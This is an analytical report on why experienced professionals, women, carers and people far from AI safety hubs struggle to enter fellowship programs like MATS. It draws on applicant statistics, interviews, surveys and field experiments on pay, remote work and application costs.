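On the same website, MATS's *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* breaks down the last four of these cohorts by gender. The table below shows women's share of the applicants who stated their gender, and the shares of men and women who met the mentors' standard. MATS had to estimate who met that standard in the first two cohorts.

| Cohort | Women among applicants | Men who passed | Women who passed |
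|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 24% | 8.2% | 11.1% |
| Summer 2025 | 27% | 7.0% | 5.3% |
| Winter 2026 | 29% | 9.3% | 10.2% |
| Summer 2026 | 31% | 8.3% | 7.0% |

Women passed at a higher rate than men in two cohorts and a lower rate in the other two. These differences are uncertain because few women passed in any one cohort (only 12 in summer 2025). Across all four cohorts, 8.2% of men and 7.8% of women passed. Women made up 29% of applicants who stated their gender and 28% of those who passed, so nearly all of the gap in numbers existed before anyone reviewed the applications.

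MATS reported similar results for an earlier cohort in a comment on a survey of the field. In winter 2023–24, women were about 18% of applicants (4.6 men for every woman) and 20% of fellows (four men for every woman). Among mentors, there were 12 men for every woman.

These figures are consistent with relocation and childcare deterring women, but another likely explanation is the gender balance of the fields that programs recruit from. MATS estimates that men make up about 80% of people in software engineering and physics, and about 60% in mathematics. If a program recruits mostly from software engineering and physics, a pool that is 31% female has a higher share of women than those fields do. Women may be underrepresented because they left the path to AI safety long before the application stage.

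A program's research topics also affect the gender balance of its applicants. Across two earlier cohorts, MATS found that applicants interested in interpretability had the highest share of men, and those interested in AI governance had the highest share of women. A program that added governance places could therefore attract a higher share of women without making it easier for mothers to attend.

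Reviewers could be biased against women even if men and women pass at similar rates. If the cost of attending deterred all but the strongest women, the women who applied would be stronger on average than the men, and fair reviewers would pass a higher share of them. Comparing men and women with similar qualifications and test results would be a better check for bias.

The rise in women's share is also less certain than it appears in the table, because 38% of applicants for summer 2026 have no gender recorded. Women would make up 27% of all applicants if they were 20% of that group, and about 35% if they were 40% of it. Part of the apparent rise could come from changes in who answers the gender question.

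MATS's own figures support a rise in women's share of applicants over a longer period, but not a steady one. MATS reports 2.6 male applicants for every woman in summer 2024, so women were about 28% of applicants. That is higher than the site's figure for the following winter. According to the site, however, MATS collected no demographic data for summer 2024, which is hard to reconcile with MATS's comment.

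Women's share of applicants rose by about two percentage points when MATS shortened its form, but it had risen by a similar amount in each of the two previous cohorts, so there is no sign that the shorter form attracted women in particular. Data on race are even harder to interpret because the groups are small and many answers are missing.

### Age, experience, country and children

None of the in-person programs in this comparison publishes figures on its applicants' ages, years of work experience, countries of residence or whether they have children. These figures are the most relevant to mid-career applicants, carers and people who live far from the hubs.

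The little information available on experience covers fellows rather than applicants. In 2023, MATS said that about 10% of its fellows were postdoctoral researchers and that it wanted more. It was relying on the AI safety community to reach them and suspected that this wasn't working. A postdoc may be 29 and never have worked outside a university, so the figure doesn't show how many fellows were mid-career.

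Pivotal describes past fellows as ranging from first-semester undergraduates to software engineers with decades in industry. This shows that experienced people can get in, but not how many do.

The MATS website reports applicants' education, but the figures for summer 2026 add up to only 75%. Its commentary also describes the share of applicants with bachelor's degrees as growing, while the table shows it falling. The figures are too unreliable to show a trend, and education is in any case a poor substitute for age or work experience.

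About half of MATS fellows are international, according to MATS. This could include a Canadian already studying at Stanford as well as someone moving from Lagos. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of applicants are international. If it were three-quarters, international applicants must be getting rejected or turning down places more often than other applicants, but if it were only a quarter, they would be doing unusually well.

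Programs could collect most of this information with a short optional form that reviewers never see. It could ask about age, years of full-time work, country of residence and caring responsibilities. Asking the same questions of people who decline an offer would help distinguish those who don't apply from those who apply and then find they can't come.

The South African fellow suggests publishing the age, education and background of people whom programs have accepted, so that a program's reputation doesn't put off promising applicants. A 45-year-old accountant could then check, before spending 20 hours applying, whether a program had ever accepted anyone like her.

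## What career changers report in interviews and personal accounts

Application records don't show whether someone has children, savings or a passport that makes travel easy, so most of the evidence on these circumstances comes from people describing their own attempts to enter the field.

The most recent interviews, from 2026, cover 18 experienced professionals, seven of whom felt they could not keep going. The professionals had worked for an average of 15 years, and some for more than 30, in fields that included law, government and healthcare. The interviewers also spoke to seven people who lead organisations or help them find staff.

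The career changers mostly described jobs rather than research programs. Someone might move to London for a permanent salaried job but not for three months on a stipend, so the interviews may understate how much relocation and lost income matter for programs. The interviews are a better guide to the burden of preparing and applying, which is similar for jobs and programs.

Most interviewees had spent hundreds of hours on applications, courses, fellowships, conferences and mentoring. Someone with two free hours each weekday evening would need 20 weeks to put in even 200 hours. Five said that organisations often greatly underestimated how long applications would take, and one had found several essay questions in forms that were meant to take half an hour. A senior professional applying for a job managing a small team went through eight stages in eight months, including eight hours of work tests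 and a work trial.

Some work tests also last several days and take place in person. One interviewee pointed out that people who live outside a few places then have to arrange travel, a visa and time away from their commitments. They face the same barriers as applicants to an in-person program, on a smaller scale, before they know whether they have the job.

Three interviewees could afford the change themselves but knew others who could not, which is second-hand evidence about people who were probably outside the sample. The interviewers describe financial strain and doubt about whether trying is worthwhile as separate reasons for giving up, but do not say how many of the seven who felt unable to continue had each reason. Some of the seven may therefore not have run out of money.

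Three people had won transition grants or paid fellowships, but one person who completed the move found such grants opaque and hard to navigate. BlueDot publishes its criteria, so its applicants may instead struggle to judge whether they meet them. For example, it looks for people who can identify important uncertainties and notice when an approach is failing, and applicants cannot easily check whether they have these abilities.

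The interviewers found most of the 18 through an earlier article they had written. For that article, they approached about 20 organisations and got seven interviews, including two with the same person, and one written reply. They concluded that people outside research have no reliable way into AI safety without a personal connection, and they invited readers to get in touch. Readers who agreed with this conclusion were probably more likely to respond.

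Two people who were trying to enter the field wrote the earlier article, and they acknowledged that this inclined them to see a problem. One had run operations for small firms in former Soviet countries. He lived far from the hubs, where employers did not know his university or the companies he had worked for. He found about six fellowships for non-researchers, applied to four and got into one.

Seven out of 18 is 39%, but the share among all experienced people trying to enter the field could be much lower or higher. People who had found work quickly or had given up a year before had little reason to answer the interviewers' invitation. The interviewers also did not separate people who had succeeded from those still trying.

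Some people may also soften what they report. One interviewee held back criticism of an organisation because it provided references and had connections to other organisations where the interviewee might later apply. Anonymous interviews reduce this problem, but people who write publicly under their own names still face it.

### Credentials, contacts and money

Khvostov, the former editor who argued that barriers interlock, also considers how much one person can do about each of them. People can partly make up for a foreign degree or an unfamiliar career by publishing good work. Khvostov published small sets of tests for AI models instead of waiting for someone to recognise his credentials.

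He argues that individual effort often cannot make up for a lack of money or contacts. He considers the lack of contacts the hardest barrier, because people get feedback, hear about projects and learn which organisations are credible through informal networks. A newcomer who lives far away may not even know whom to ask.

Even a lack of credentials is easier to fix with money, because publishing good work takes time. Khvostov observes that people with jobs and dependants do this on top of their paid work, and that their rest, health and relationships suffer. A person who can afford three months off can build a portfolio that might otherwise take a year of evenings.

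Khvostov also explains that watching an event online is a poor substitute for attending because people get jobs and projects through in-person hallway conversations, demonstrations and introductions. A livestream gives them the talks, which are often easy to find afterwards. Travel grants help, but he finds them limited, competitive and often easier for students to use than for people in mid-career.

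MATS makes much the same argument for attending in person. If both are right, people who cannot attend miss a lot, and recorded lectures would not replace most of it.

Missing a program can also put someone at a disadvantage when they later apply for jobs. In the 2026 interviews, five people involved in hiring described screening questions that favoured familiarity with the community, such as having attended its events or programs. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* reports on the hiring needs of 38 leaders of AI safety organisations. MATS, GovAI, ERA and Pivotal were among the first six names in the leaders' list of recommended ways to gain skills.

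Language is a less visible barrier. Khvostov worries that readers in the field may mistake an unfamiliar style of argument for poor thinking, for example when a writer shows authority by drawing ideas together instead of stating every uncertainty. He used an AI model to help translate his essay, but using AI this way might count against an applicant to MATS.

Khvostov has lived in the United States for a few years. His essay is persuasive about how these barriers work, but he cannot know how many editors in Tbilisi or Almaty face them.

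### Fitting the change around work and family

*Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) is a freelance web designer's account of treating her paid work as a side project for six months. "Generalist" here means someone whose skills lie outside research and policy. She took courses, went to events and did two unpaid projects, including a complete redesign of an organisation's website. By June 2026 she had promising leads but no paid contract.

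As a freelancer, Marais could presumably move client work to the evening and spend the day on AI safety, which a nurse on fixed shifts could not do. When a commenter mentioned a new residency for generalists, she replied that she would love to see opportunities that did not require people to relocate for months.

Her readers added their own experiences. One said that a mentor was leaving the field because she had family obligations and needed an income. Another reader had been unemployed for 15 months and had spent more than six of them looking for an operations job. A software engineer said he would happily take a large pay cut to work on the field's problems full time, but struggled to contribute much alongside a full-time job. A program that judged commitment by spare time might reject him, even though he would pass a test based on willingness to accept low pay.

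Another reader's simpler explanation was that the field is competitive. He argued that if employers were desperate for generalists, people would not have to work unpaid for months to get a job. To him, it sounded more like publishing. Competition can lengthen everyone's search without any structural barrier, but a longer search is still harder for people who have rent to pay.

Cameron Holmes moved into AI safety while raising two young daughters, after more than a decade building software in finance. Finding a job took him about 18 months. He applied for ten positions without getting an interview, and he took a BlueDot course in the evenings with his wife's support. In January 2025 he became a research manager at MATS in London, where he had already been going to meetups.

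Holmes, who now supports MATS fellows, took a substantial pay cut, but only after he and his family had agreed on the minimum income they needed. They also insisted on stability, which ruled out short-term or grant-funded work. Research fellowships are usually both, so he probably could not have accepted one.

His experience points to a barrier that a larger stipend might not remove. A family may accept a lower monthly income but refuse a 12-week position with nothing certain afterwards. His experience also shows that some mid-career people can enter the field without a fellowship, at least if they live near a hub and want a job that uses their existing skills.

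For others, having to move is enough to rule out these programs. In a separate discussion, someone who considered AI safety the most important work they could do wrote that they now had a family and so could not just move to the Bay Area or London. A career-advice organisation replied by inviting them to apply for its help. Advice might help them find a remote job, but they would still have to move for a fellowship in Berkeley.

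### Passports and distance

For people with weak passports, the preparation can take many times longer than the program. In *junk heap homotopy's Shortform*, an aspiring researcher thought the most workable route to Berkeley was to spend two or three years on a master's degree and use it to gain residency in a country such as Canada. A doctor asked other readers whether it was worth practising medicine for another five years to secure permanent residence in the United States before moving into AI safety.

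Both were planning how to live or work near a hub long term. Someone who wanted to attend only one program might manage with a J-1 visa, if their nationality allowed it. But fellows often hope to stay in the field, and a three-month visa is less attractive if they expect not to be allowed to work nearby afterwards.

In *Mid-Career Transition into High-Impact Roles from South Asia*, a finance professional asked how far location would limit their options and whether someone with an established career should take a fellowship or apply directly for jobs. The second question shows that mid-career applicants may hesitate over fellowships even before comparing stipends, because entering one can look like starting again.

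*The AI safety conversation is missing 1.4 billion people*, a 2026 account from Nigeria, describes a shortage of money and colleagues. The writer could count the people doing AI safety work in Africa on two hands, and most of them did it alongside other work. This is an impression, but if it is roughly right, newcomers in most African cities have nobody nearby who could supervise a first project or write a reference.

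Brookings' *Is open-access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries?* also warns that lack of money and strict visa requirements could exclude African developers from global safety research networks. This is support for the same mechanism from a source other than applicants, but it does not include a count of the people affected.

### Surveys of perceived barriers

Surveys reach more people than interviews, but none of the available surveys includes questions directly about in-person research programs. For *Thank You For Your Time*, Michaels (2024) surveyed people looking for jobs in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and that gave rise to much of AI safety. She received 91 responses in August and September 2023, mainly through online groups for people interested in these careers. About 30% of respondents were mid-career or senior.

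She asked what was preventing people from finding the right job and grouped their answers by theme.

| Barrier | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Needing to switch fields | 19 |
| Low confidence or similar difficulties | 15 |
| Competition for jobs | 13 |
| Age, either too young or too old | 11 |
| Few jobs that fit | 11 |
| Immigration problems or perceived discrimination by country or region | 11 |
| Unreasonable demands during hiring | 10 |
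| Unclear what employers want | 8 |
| No professional network | 7 |
| Too little time for the search | 5 |
| Salary requirements | 4 |

Taken at face value, the survey responses suggest that time and pay matter much less than immigration. But people with no time to look for a job had little reason to be in these groups, and even less reason to fill in a survey. Pay may also be less of a concern for people seeking a permanent job than for people considering a three-month stipend.

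In Michaels's 19 follow-up interviews, which lasted about 15 minutes each, several people said their savings were running out. One had no reliable computer or internet connection and could apply for jobs only at work, on their employer's equipment. Some could not take time away from work or family to continue with long tests.

Michaels interviewed people in Africa and South America but did not report their answers by region. She could not interview anyone in Asia because of the time difference. She also did not ask about nationality or gender, which she later called a mistake, so the survey cannot show whether these barriers affect some groups more than others.

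A survey of 37 people in Australia and New Zealand focused on AI safety and explicitly covered money. Seventeen respondents already worked in AI safety, and the other 20 hoped to. The organiser first held 35 interviews of about an hour each and used the answers to list 15 barriers. Respondents then rated each barrier from 0 (not at all) to 5 (extremely).

Respondents rated how much "financial limitations", such as having to take unpaid time off to gain skills, had hindered their pursuit of an AI safety career. The average rating was 2.24, a little above "somewhat". It was 2.92 among the 13 people interested in governance and 1.90 among the 21 interested in technical work. That gap fits the difference in what the two groups can usually earn, but it comes from very few people.

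A lack of well-paid local jobs scored highest, at 3.11, followed by a lack of mentorship at 3.03. A lack of good local training programs scored 2.49. The list had no question about moving abroad, visas or dependants, so a high score for local jobs could come from someone who refused to leave Melbourne, was unable to leave, or was willing to leave but preferred to stay.

The contrast with Michaels's results also suggests that question wording matters. Salary came up only four times when people named barriers in their own words, whereas money had a moderate average score when people were asked about it directly. The two groups differ in many other ways, so it is unclear from the surveys how much of the contrast comes from the wording.

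In a much larger survey of the effective altruism community, 1,756 people answered a question about barriers to greater involvement. Of these, 29% cited too few suitable job opportunities and 23% cited the difficulty of getting an "EA job". The survey's analysts were unsure whether respondents took "EA job" to mean a job at an effective altruism organisation or any high-impact job. The question is too broad to show whether anyone was unable to attend a program.

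*Analysis of AI safety surveys for field-building insights* reports that industry professionals who answered an early 2021 survey were more concerned about funding than academics were. One would expect this if they had higher salaries to lose. However, many of today's programs did not exist then, and the division between industry and academia was blurry.

### Where organisers and applicants disagree

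Advisers and employers often explain these difficulties differently from career changers. Successif, which advises mid-career and senior professionals, bases its account on more than 400 sessions with over 200 people. It acknowledges worries about money, location and family, but gives far more space to self-doubt, fear of rejection and a lack of strategy. It describes a client who spoke to about 100 people before finding a suitable job as an example of resilience.

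Michaels's survey gives some support for that emphasis, since low confidence was mentioned second most often. But 100 half-hour conversations take 50 hours, and a single parent may lack the time rather than the resilience. Successif's advisers also meet people who have found time to seek advice, so they may see more cases that encouragement can help.

Successif lists "I am too old for a transition" among beliefs that often lack real evidence. Successif may be right about many jobs, but a 48-year-old engineer who looked at CBAI's summer program would probably have been ineligible, and greater confidence would only have led to a wasted application.

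Experienced career changers also say that others make assumptions about their former professions. A public-health specialist with more than 20 years' experience said several people had told her that former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound for AI safety. She objected that public-health workers constantly make decisions with too little information.

Hiring organisations have evidence that applicants do not see. One organisation in the 2026 interviews received 670 applications for a single job. Another found that people with impressive operational experience did surprisingly badly in work trials, while a candidate with a less obvious background did well. Some rejections that look like prejudice against outsiders may therefore reflect performance. Seven of the professionals wanted better feedback, without which they have little way to tell whether prejudice or performance explains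 a rejection.

Employers see only the people who reach them. After filling an operations job through a referral, one leader of a small research organisation no longer considered hiring a major difficulty. That may be true for the organisation but show little about people who had no one to refer them.

The two sides sometimes agree. Marais doubted the common advice to write publicly, and a hiring manager replied that he did too. He would rather see people demonstrate success at the work they want to do. He also found it useful to get referrals from people he knew, but acknowledged that they kept him from hiring outside his circle.

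Organisers disagree about how much newcomers need to learn. Several leaders in the earlier set of interviews thought that a competent senior professional could learn enough for most generalist jobs within weeks, and *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* suggests about a week's reading and a weekend workshop. A former head of a regional AI safety group doubted this, unless the person received extensive individual mentoring. If the shorter estimates are right, many experienced people could skip a long program. Being unable to attend one is a greater loss if he is right, because programs provide that kind of mentoring.

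### People who never start

Suppose 100 people look at a program and 40 rule it out because they cannot relocate. Of the other 60, 15 later run short of money. An interviewer who recruits from those 60 will hear about money from a quarter of them and about relocation from none, although relocation was a barrier for more than twice as many people. Interviews with people who are still trying can therefore produce the wrong ranking of barriers, even if everyone answers honestly.

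Some people never reach the application page. In May 2026, a former Google employee who organises an effective altruism group in San Francisco used LinkedIn to invite laid-off technology workers to calls about careers in AI safety. *Learnings from a 'viral' Linkedin post* reports that 27 people booked calls within 24 hours, and about 11 of the calls had taken place when she wrote it. She had expected callers who already knew the field and wanted help with their next step.

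Many of them instead needed an introduction to AI safety. Some had worked in trust and safety, where technology companies deal with abuse and harmful content, and assumed that AI safety was an extension of it. Even an engineer had trouble using her list of resources without someone to explain it.

Most of these callers had not got far enough to consider stipends or visas, so neither had kept them out. Once they know about the field, some may find that they cannot leave home for three months. By July, one mid-career program lead had won a place at a residency in Las Vegas. Following up with all the callers, including those who lost interest, would show which barriers they met first, though only among people curious enough to book a call.

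## Experiments in other job markets on pay, flexibility and application costs

People who have struggled to enter AI safety can say what held them back, but not how many others would apply if a program paid more or asked for less work. An experiment can measure this by offering different terms to similar people and comparing who applies. No AI safety program appears to have published one. Economists have run several in other fields, mainly on office work, public-service jobs and government benefits.

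### Paying people to apply

*The Selection of Talent* (Abebe, Caria and Ortiz-Ospina, 2021) reports an experiment with an employer hiring clerical staff in Addis Ababa. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials, describes the design in *Attracting Talented Workers by Reducing Application Costs in Ethiopia*. Over 16 weeks, 4,689 people called to ask about the job, and the researchers randomly divided them into three equal groups. The first group heard that the job paid 1,600 birr ($74) a month. The second heard the same and was offered 100 birr ($4.50) for completing a testing session. The third heard that the job paid 3,200 birr a month, with no payment for applying.

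In the first group, 41% of callers applied. The small payment raised this by 11.5 percentage points and the doubled wage by 18.7. But even for one month of employment, the higher wage cost 16 times as much as the payment. The competition was at least as tough as at MATS. The employer offered three jobs every two weeks, so about one applicant in 100 could get one.

Many of the extra applicants were very able. In a World Bank blog post about an earlier version of the results, Caria reported that the payment doubled the number of applicants whose cognitive scores would have put them in the top tenth of the first group. About 640 people applied in that group, so about 64 were in its top tenth. The payment brought in some 180 more applicants, including about 64 more high scorers. These figures combine two versions of the results, but they suggest that more than a third of the additional applicants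 scored as high as the top tenth of the first group.

The payment mattered because applying was expensive. Jobseekers had to visit the firm several times, pay for transport and give up casual work. Using a model, the researchers estimated the average cost at up to 13% of the monthly wage, or about twice the payment. Up to 30% of the people who weren't offered the payment could not afford to apply.

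In the model, more able jobseekers also faced higher application costs, which Abebe and colleagues attribute to "dynamic selection". Able people who can easily afford to apply soon find jobs and stop looking, so the able people still looking are more likely to be those who find it hard to apply.

Something similar could happen in AI safety. A talented graduate who is free to move may win a place within a year or two, while an equally talented carer stays outside the field. If so, carers would gradually become a better group to recruit from. The effect is probably weaker than in Addis Ababa because new graduates arrive every year and many able people have never considered the field.

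The improvement in Addis Ababa came mostly from women, unemployed people and people with little work experience. A payment might therefore help a recent graduate with no savings more than a mid-career engineer. MATS applicants mainly spend time rather than bus fare, and an engineer who values an hour at $90 would need almost $2,000 to compensate for a 22-hour application.

A payment of the same relative size would be more modest. The 100 birr was about 6% of a month's pay, and 6% of a month's stipend in January 2027 is roughly $430, enough to cover 22 hours at about $20 an hour. Paying that to each of the 804 people who reached the stream applications in summer 2026 would have cost about $350,000, as much as 18 full stipends.

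Unlike the payment, the doubled wage led to fewer interviews and job offers elsewhere, and a month later people in the high-wage group were about two percentage points less likely to have started a new job. J-PAL suggests that they spent money on this application that they needed for others. A program that raises its stipend without shortening its application could have the same effect on the people it rejects, who may have had no time left to apply to SPAR or ERA.

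In a second experiment, recruiters at other firms who saw anonymised CVs were more than twice as likely to pick applicants from the payment group as from the first group. Employers don't seem to expect these results, since 66% of managers underestimated the test scores of the people the payment attracted. Program organisers have no obvious reason to guess better, because they also never see the people who decide not to apply.

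### When a burden helps and when it harms

*Self-Targeting*, the Indonesian study, is the best experimental support for requiring some effort from applicants. The researchers worked with the government in 400 villages on a cash benefit for very poor families, worth about $130 a year for six years. In half the villages, officials visited households they thought might be poor and enrolled those that passed an asset test. In the other half, families had to travel to a registration site and queue to take the same test, which cost them an average of about $1.70 in time and travel.

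Recipients in villages that required an application were poorer, spending 21% less on average than recipients in villages where officials chose whom to visit. Among the poorest 5% of households, 16% received the benefit in the villages that required an application and 7% in the others. Better-off families mostly did not apply because they expected to fail the test. But only about 60% of the very poorest families applied, so even this small burden may have put off some of the people who needed the money most.

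Research programs already require an application, so the more useful comparison is between a small burden and a larger one. The Indonesian experiment in *Self-Targeting* also tested this by moving some registration sites further away and, in some villages, requiring both spouses to attend. The greater distance reduced the number of applicants, but it deterred rich and poor in roughly equal proportions. Neither change improved the selection, so *Self-Targeting* supports requiring a short form much more than adding ten hours of essays.

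In the United States, making it harder to apply for disability benefits made selection worse. *Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) studied the closure of 118 Social Security offices, where staff help people apply for these benefits but do not decide who gets them. The study compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas that lost theirs at least two years later. After a closure, applications fell by 10% and the number of people receiving benefits fell by 16%.

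The average affected area had 3.3 fewer applications and 2.6 fewer approvals each quarter. Nearly 80% of the people deterred would therefore have qualified, compared with about 55% of ordinary applicants. The closures had the largest effect on people with serious but not extreme disabilities.

| Type of applicant | Fall in applications |
|---|---|
| Never approved | 5% |
| Approved only on appeal | 34% |
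| Approved at once, might recover | 17% |
| Approved at once, not expected to recover | 3% |

The most severely disabled people had the most to gain and kept applying. Many of those who never qualified had earned little or nothing in the previous two years, which may be why they kept applying too.

One reason the two countries differ is that people in Indonesia could better judge their chances. Organisers there held meetings to explain that the benefit was for the very poor, and gave examples of the test questions. A family with a motorbike and a good roof could guess it would not qualify. An American with chronic back pain and depression may have had no idea whether an examiner would approve them, and many of those deterred would have succeeded only after an appeal.

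The effect also depended on the kind of burden. The Indonesian families gave up a few hours, which cost richer people more in lost earnings. The American closures took away help with complicated paperwork, which hurt people with little education more. Applications fell by 14% among people who had not finished high school and by 5% among college graduates. Deshpande and Li attribute only 4% of the fall to longer drives, and 54% to crowding at the remaining offices.

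A long application to a research program is more like the American case. Applicants find it hard to judge their chances, and the work is easier with help. Someone at a university with an AI safety group can ask a former fellow to read their answers, while an accountant in Lagos has to guess what mentors want. Programs could make the burden more like the Indonesian one by publishing successful applications and explaining clearly what kinds of applicants they reject.

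The American study also offers some support for demanding applications, depending on whom a program wants. By the government's standard for who deserves benefits, the closures did 5.4 times as much harm as good. But if only the most severely disabled people count as deserving, the closures did more good than harm, because nearly all of those people still applied. A program that wants only applicants who are outstanding on every measure may lose few of them to a long form. The form is more likely to deter a capable person with an unusual CV whose chances are good but far from certain.

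### Higher pay and ability

In 2011, the Mexican government recruited 350 community development agents for poor and often violent areas. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2012) used the recruitment drive to test the effect of wages. Advertisements offered 5,000 pesos a month (about $500) at 65 randomly chosen recruitment sites and 3,750 pesos at 41 others. According to J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, 2,254 people applied and took a three-hour exam.

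The higher wage attracted people who had earned 22% more in their previous jobs and scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on an intelligence test (a standard deviation measures how widely scores vary). A small increase in the average can produce a proportionally much larger increase in the number of very strong applicants. Suppose research ability among MATS applicants followed a bell curve, and a higher stipend shifted the whole curve up by 0.19 standard deviations. If 5.7% of applicants met a given standard before, 8.2% would meet it after the shift. In a pool of 2,203 people, mentors would have about 181 strong candidates to choose from instead of 126.

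The higher wage offer in the Mexican experiment was 33% above the lower one, close to the 28% by which MATS has raised its stipend since summer 2026. Mexican applicants had earned an average of 4,276 pesos in their last jobs, so the lower offer was a pay cut for a typical applicant and the higher one was a raise. The MATS increase, by contrast, did not turn a pay cut into a raise for either the engineer or the graduate in the household budgets. Anthropic's stipend for safety fellows would give the engineer a small raise.

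Higher pay also made people more likely to accept a job offer. At the lower wage, 42.9% accepted, compared with 58% at the higher one. A program's acceptance rate could not rise this much if most people already accept, and programs rarely publish their acceptance rates. The people who would decline over money may also never have applied.

Dal Bó and colleagues did not track the agents after they were hired, so the experiment doesn't show whether the more able applicants did better work. An intelligence test is also a rough guide to research ability, particularly in AI safety, where a coding test predicted little about MATS fellows' later ratings.

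### Higher pay and motivation

In Mexico, the applicants attracted by the higher wage were no less public-spirited than the others, scoring 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of compassion, belief in social justice and similar attitudes. People applying for a public job may exaggerate these attitudes, but both groups had the same reason to do so.

An experiment in Uganda had the opposite result. For *Financial Incentives as Signals*, Deserranno (2019) worked with BRAC, a large development organisation that was recruiting women to promote health in their villages. The work was part-time and combined home visits with selling products such as soap and pain relievers. Actual earnings varied widely. Women received one of three leaflets, which advertised monthly earnings of up to 200,000 shillings ($59), up to 30,000, or at least 7,000.

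J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda* reports that leaflets advertising the highest earnings attracted about three applicants per vacancy, compared with two for the lowest. But women who had volunteered in health care before were less likely to apply when they saw the highest figure. The leaflets seem to have changed what people thought the job was for. Those who saw the highest figure were 6.9 percentage points more likely to think that earning money came before improving the community's health.

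The women recruited with the highest figure also did less of the health work, including checks on mothers before and after birth. They were 14 percentage points more likely to quit within two years than those recruited with the lowest. Deserranno attributes this to the loss of socially motivated recruits. A study of health workers in Zambia cites the same result as evidence of how people respond to earning less than they expected. Both explanations could be partly right, since "up to 200,000 shillings" would have led the women to expect more than most of them could earn.

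*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) avoided this problem by giving all recruits the same information once they had the job. The study randomly assigned 48 Zambian districts to one of two recruitment posters for a new government health job. One emphasised serving the community, and the other the chance to advance to better-paid work such as nursing. The job and the starting pay were the same. All the recruits then trained together for a year and learned about the same career prospects, so any later difference in their work should reflect who had applied.

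The career poster attracted applicants with better exam results, by about a sixth of a standard deviation. They also seemed slightly less devoted to their communities, but this difference was small enough to be due to chance, and it did not appear among the applicants with the best exam results. The selection panels mostly chose from this top group, so the recruits the career poster attracted were more able and about as devoted to their communities as the others.

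Those recruits made 29% more household visits than recruits from the areas with the other poster, and held twice as many community meetings. In the areas they served, the share of young children who were underweight fell by 25% relative to the other areas.

Ashraf and colleagues explain why the best applicants did not differ in how much they cared about the work. Very able people usually have other well-paid options, so those who still apply to be village health workers probably care about the work. Less able people have fewer options and may apply for the pay alone. Better rewards therefore attract less motivated people mainly among the applicants a selective employer rejects.

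This helps explain the difference from Uganda. The Zambian panels interviewed nearly five people for each job and weighted exam results heavily. BRAC's recruiting officers had only two or three applicants per vacancy, so they had little choice if the most committed women stayed away. Research programs are far more selective than either, which is some reassurance for a program that wants to raise its stipend.

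The reassurance depends on able applicants giving up better-paid work. An experienced engineer who takes three months at $40 an hour gives up a lot of pay. A talented graduate may have no better offer that season, and might see a safety program mainly as a way into a well-paid job at an AI company. Mentors would then have to judge commitment directly, whatever the stipend.

The Ugandan result is still a reason for programs to be careful about how they advertise money. A stipend stated as an annual salary at the top of a notice might lead some readers to think the program is mainly a career step. A payment for childcare, rent or health insurance may be less likely to give that impression because it only covers the expense of attending, but none of these experiments compared the two.

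### Remote work and moving

The evidence on flexibility is observational rather than from a randomised trial. *Remote Work and Job Applicant Diversity* (Hsu and Tambe, 2024) examined thousands of technical and managerial job listings at technology startups before, during and after the peak of the pandemic. When the same jobs changed from in-person to remote, the number of female applicants rose by 15% and the number from underrepresented minorities by 33%, according to the trade publication Quality Digest. Applicants' experience rose by 17%.

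Comparing the same jobs removes many differences between employers, but firms still chose which jobs to make remote and when. The pandemic also changed how many people wanted remote work. These figures are therefore less reliable than those from Mexico or Zambia, though they cover technical workers, who resemble AI safety applicants more than Zambian farmers do.

If a remote option had the same effect on a research program, the applicant pool would change noticeably but not drastically. With 15% more women and the same number of men, women would have made up about 34% of MATS applicants in summer 2026 instead of 31%, counting only those who stated their gender. The gain in applicants' experience may be more valuable, because many organisations want people who can lead work independently.

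People who take a remote job avoid a permanent move, while those who take a remote fellowship avoid a move of about three months. The shorter move is much easier for a single graduate, so the remote option would matter less. It could matter more for a mother with children at school, because her family might follow her to a new job in another city but would not change schools for twelve weeks. Hsu and Tambe's results also concern who applied, and give little evidence of how much a newcomer learns remotely.

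In the Mexican experiment, researchers randomly assigned vacancies in different municipalities to applicants, which provides some randomised evidence on distance. At the lower wage, every extra ten kilometres from home reduced the chance that an applicant would accept the job by 2.7 percentage points, but at the higher wage distance made almost no difference. Higher pay can evidently persuade people to accept a longer commute, but it may not persuade them to spend three months on another continent.

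The Zambian recruits did have to move for their year of training, and the government paid for transport, meals and accommodation. Of the 334 people it invited, 314 accepted and moved to the training school in Ndola, a large city, and 307 completed the course. Many people will evidently relocate for an in-person program when it pays their expenses and the reward is good enough.

That reward was a government job in their own community, which no AI safety program can promise. Many of the recruits also had little to give up, because about half of the adults with the necessary qualifications were out of work or in unpaid work. The posters announced the training, so people who could not leave home for a year probably never applied. Only 30% of the applicants interviewed were women, although the posters stated a preference for them. The requirement to relocate may have been one reason, but the experiment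 did not vary it.

### What a research program could expect

A shorter application, or payment for completing a long one, would probably increase the number of applicants by between a few per cent and a quarter. Applications rose by 28% in Addis Ababa, but that was among people who had already called about a job and lacked the cash to apply. The American closures changed applications by 10%. MATS's shorter form in summer 2026 may have raised applications by 3% to 24%, depending on how much they would have grown anyway. That range is consistent with the other two figures.

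A 10% increase would add 220 applicants to a program with 2,200. If they were as strong as the existing pool, about 13 would merit an offer at the usual 5.7% rate. If they were as unusually strong as the extra applicants in Addis Ababa, about 45 would. The lower figure is a safer guess, because most people who find a MATS application too long are probably short of time rather than money, and nobody has shown that they are stronger than the people who apply.

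Raising a stipend by a third would probably improve average ability by less than the 0.19 standard deviations found in Mexico, because it would still be a large pay cut for many of the experienced people who don't apply. In a program as selective as MATS, there is little reason to expect that admitted fellows would be less committed as a result, provided mentors look for commitment as well as skill.

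A remote option open to everyone might raise women's share of applicants by about three percentage points and attract somewhat more experienced people. An exception to the in-person requirement that applicants have to request would probably have a smaller effect.

These estimates are for one change at a time. If barriers interlock, as Khvostov argues, single changes could have smaller effects than estimated, and several changes together could have larger ones.

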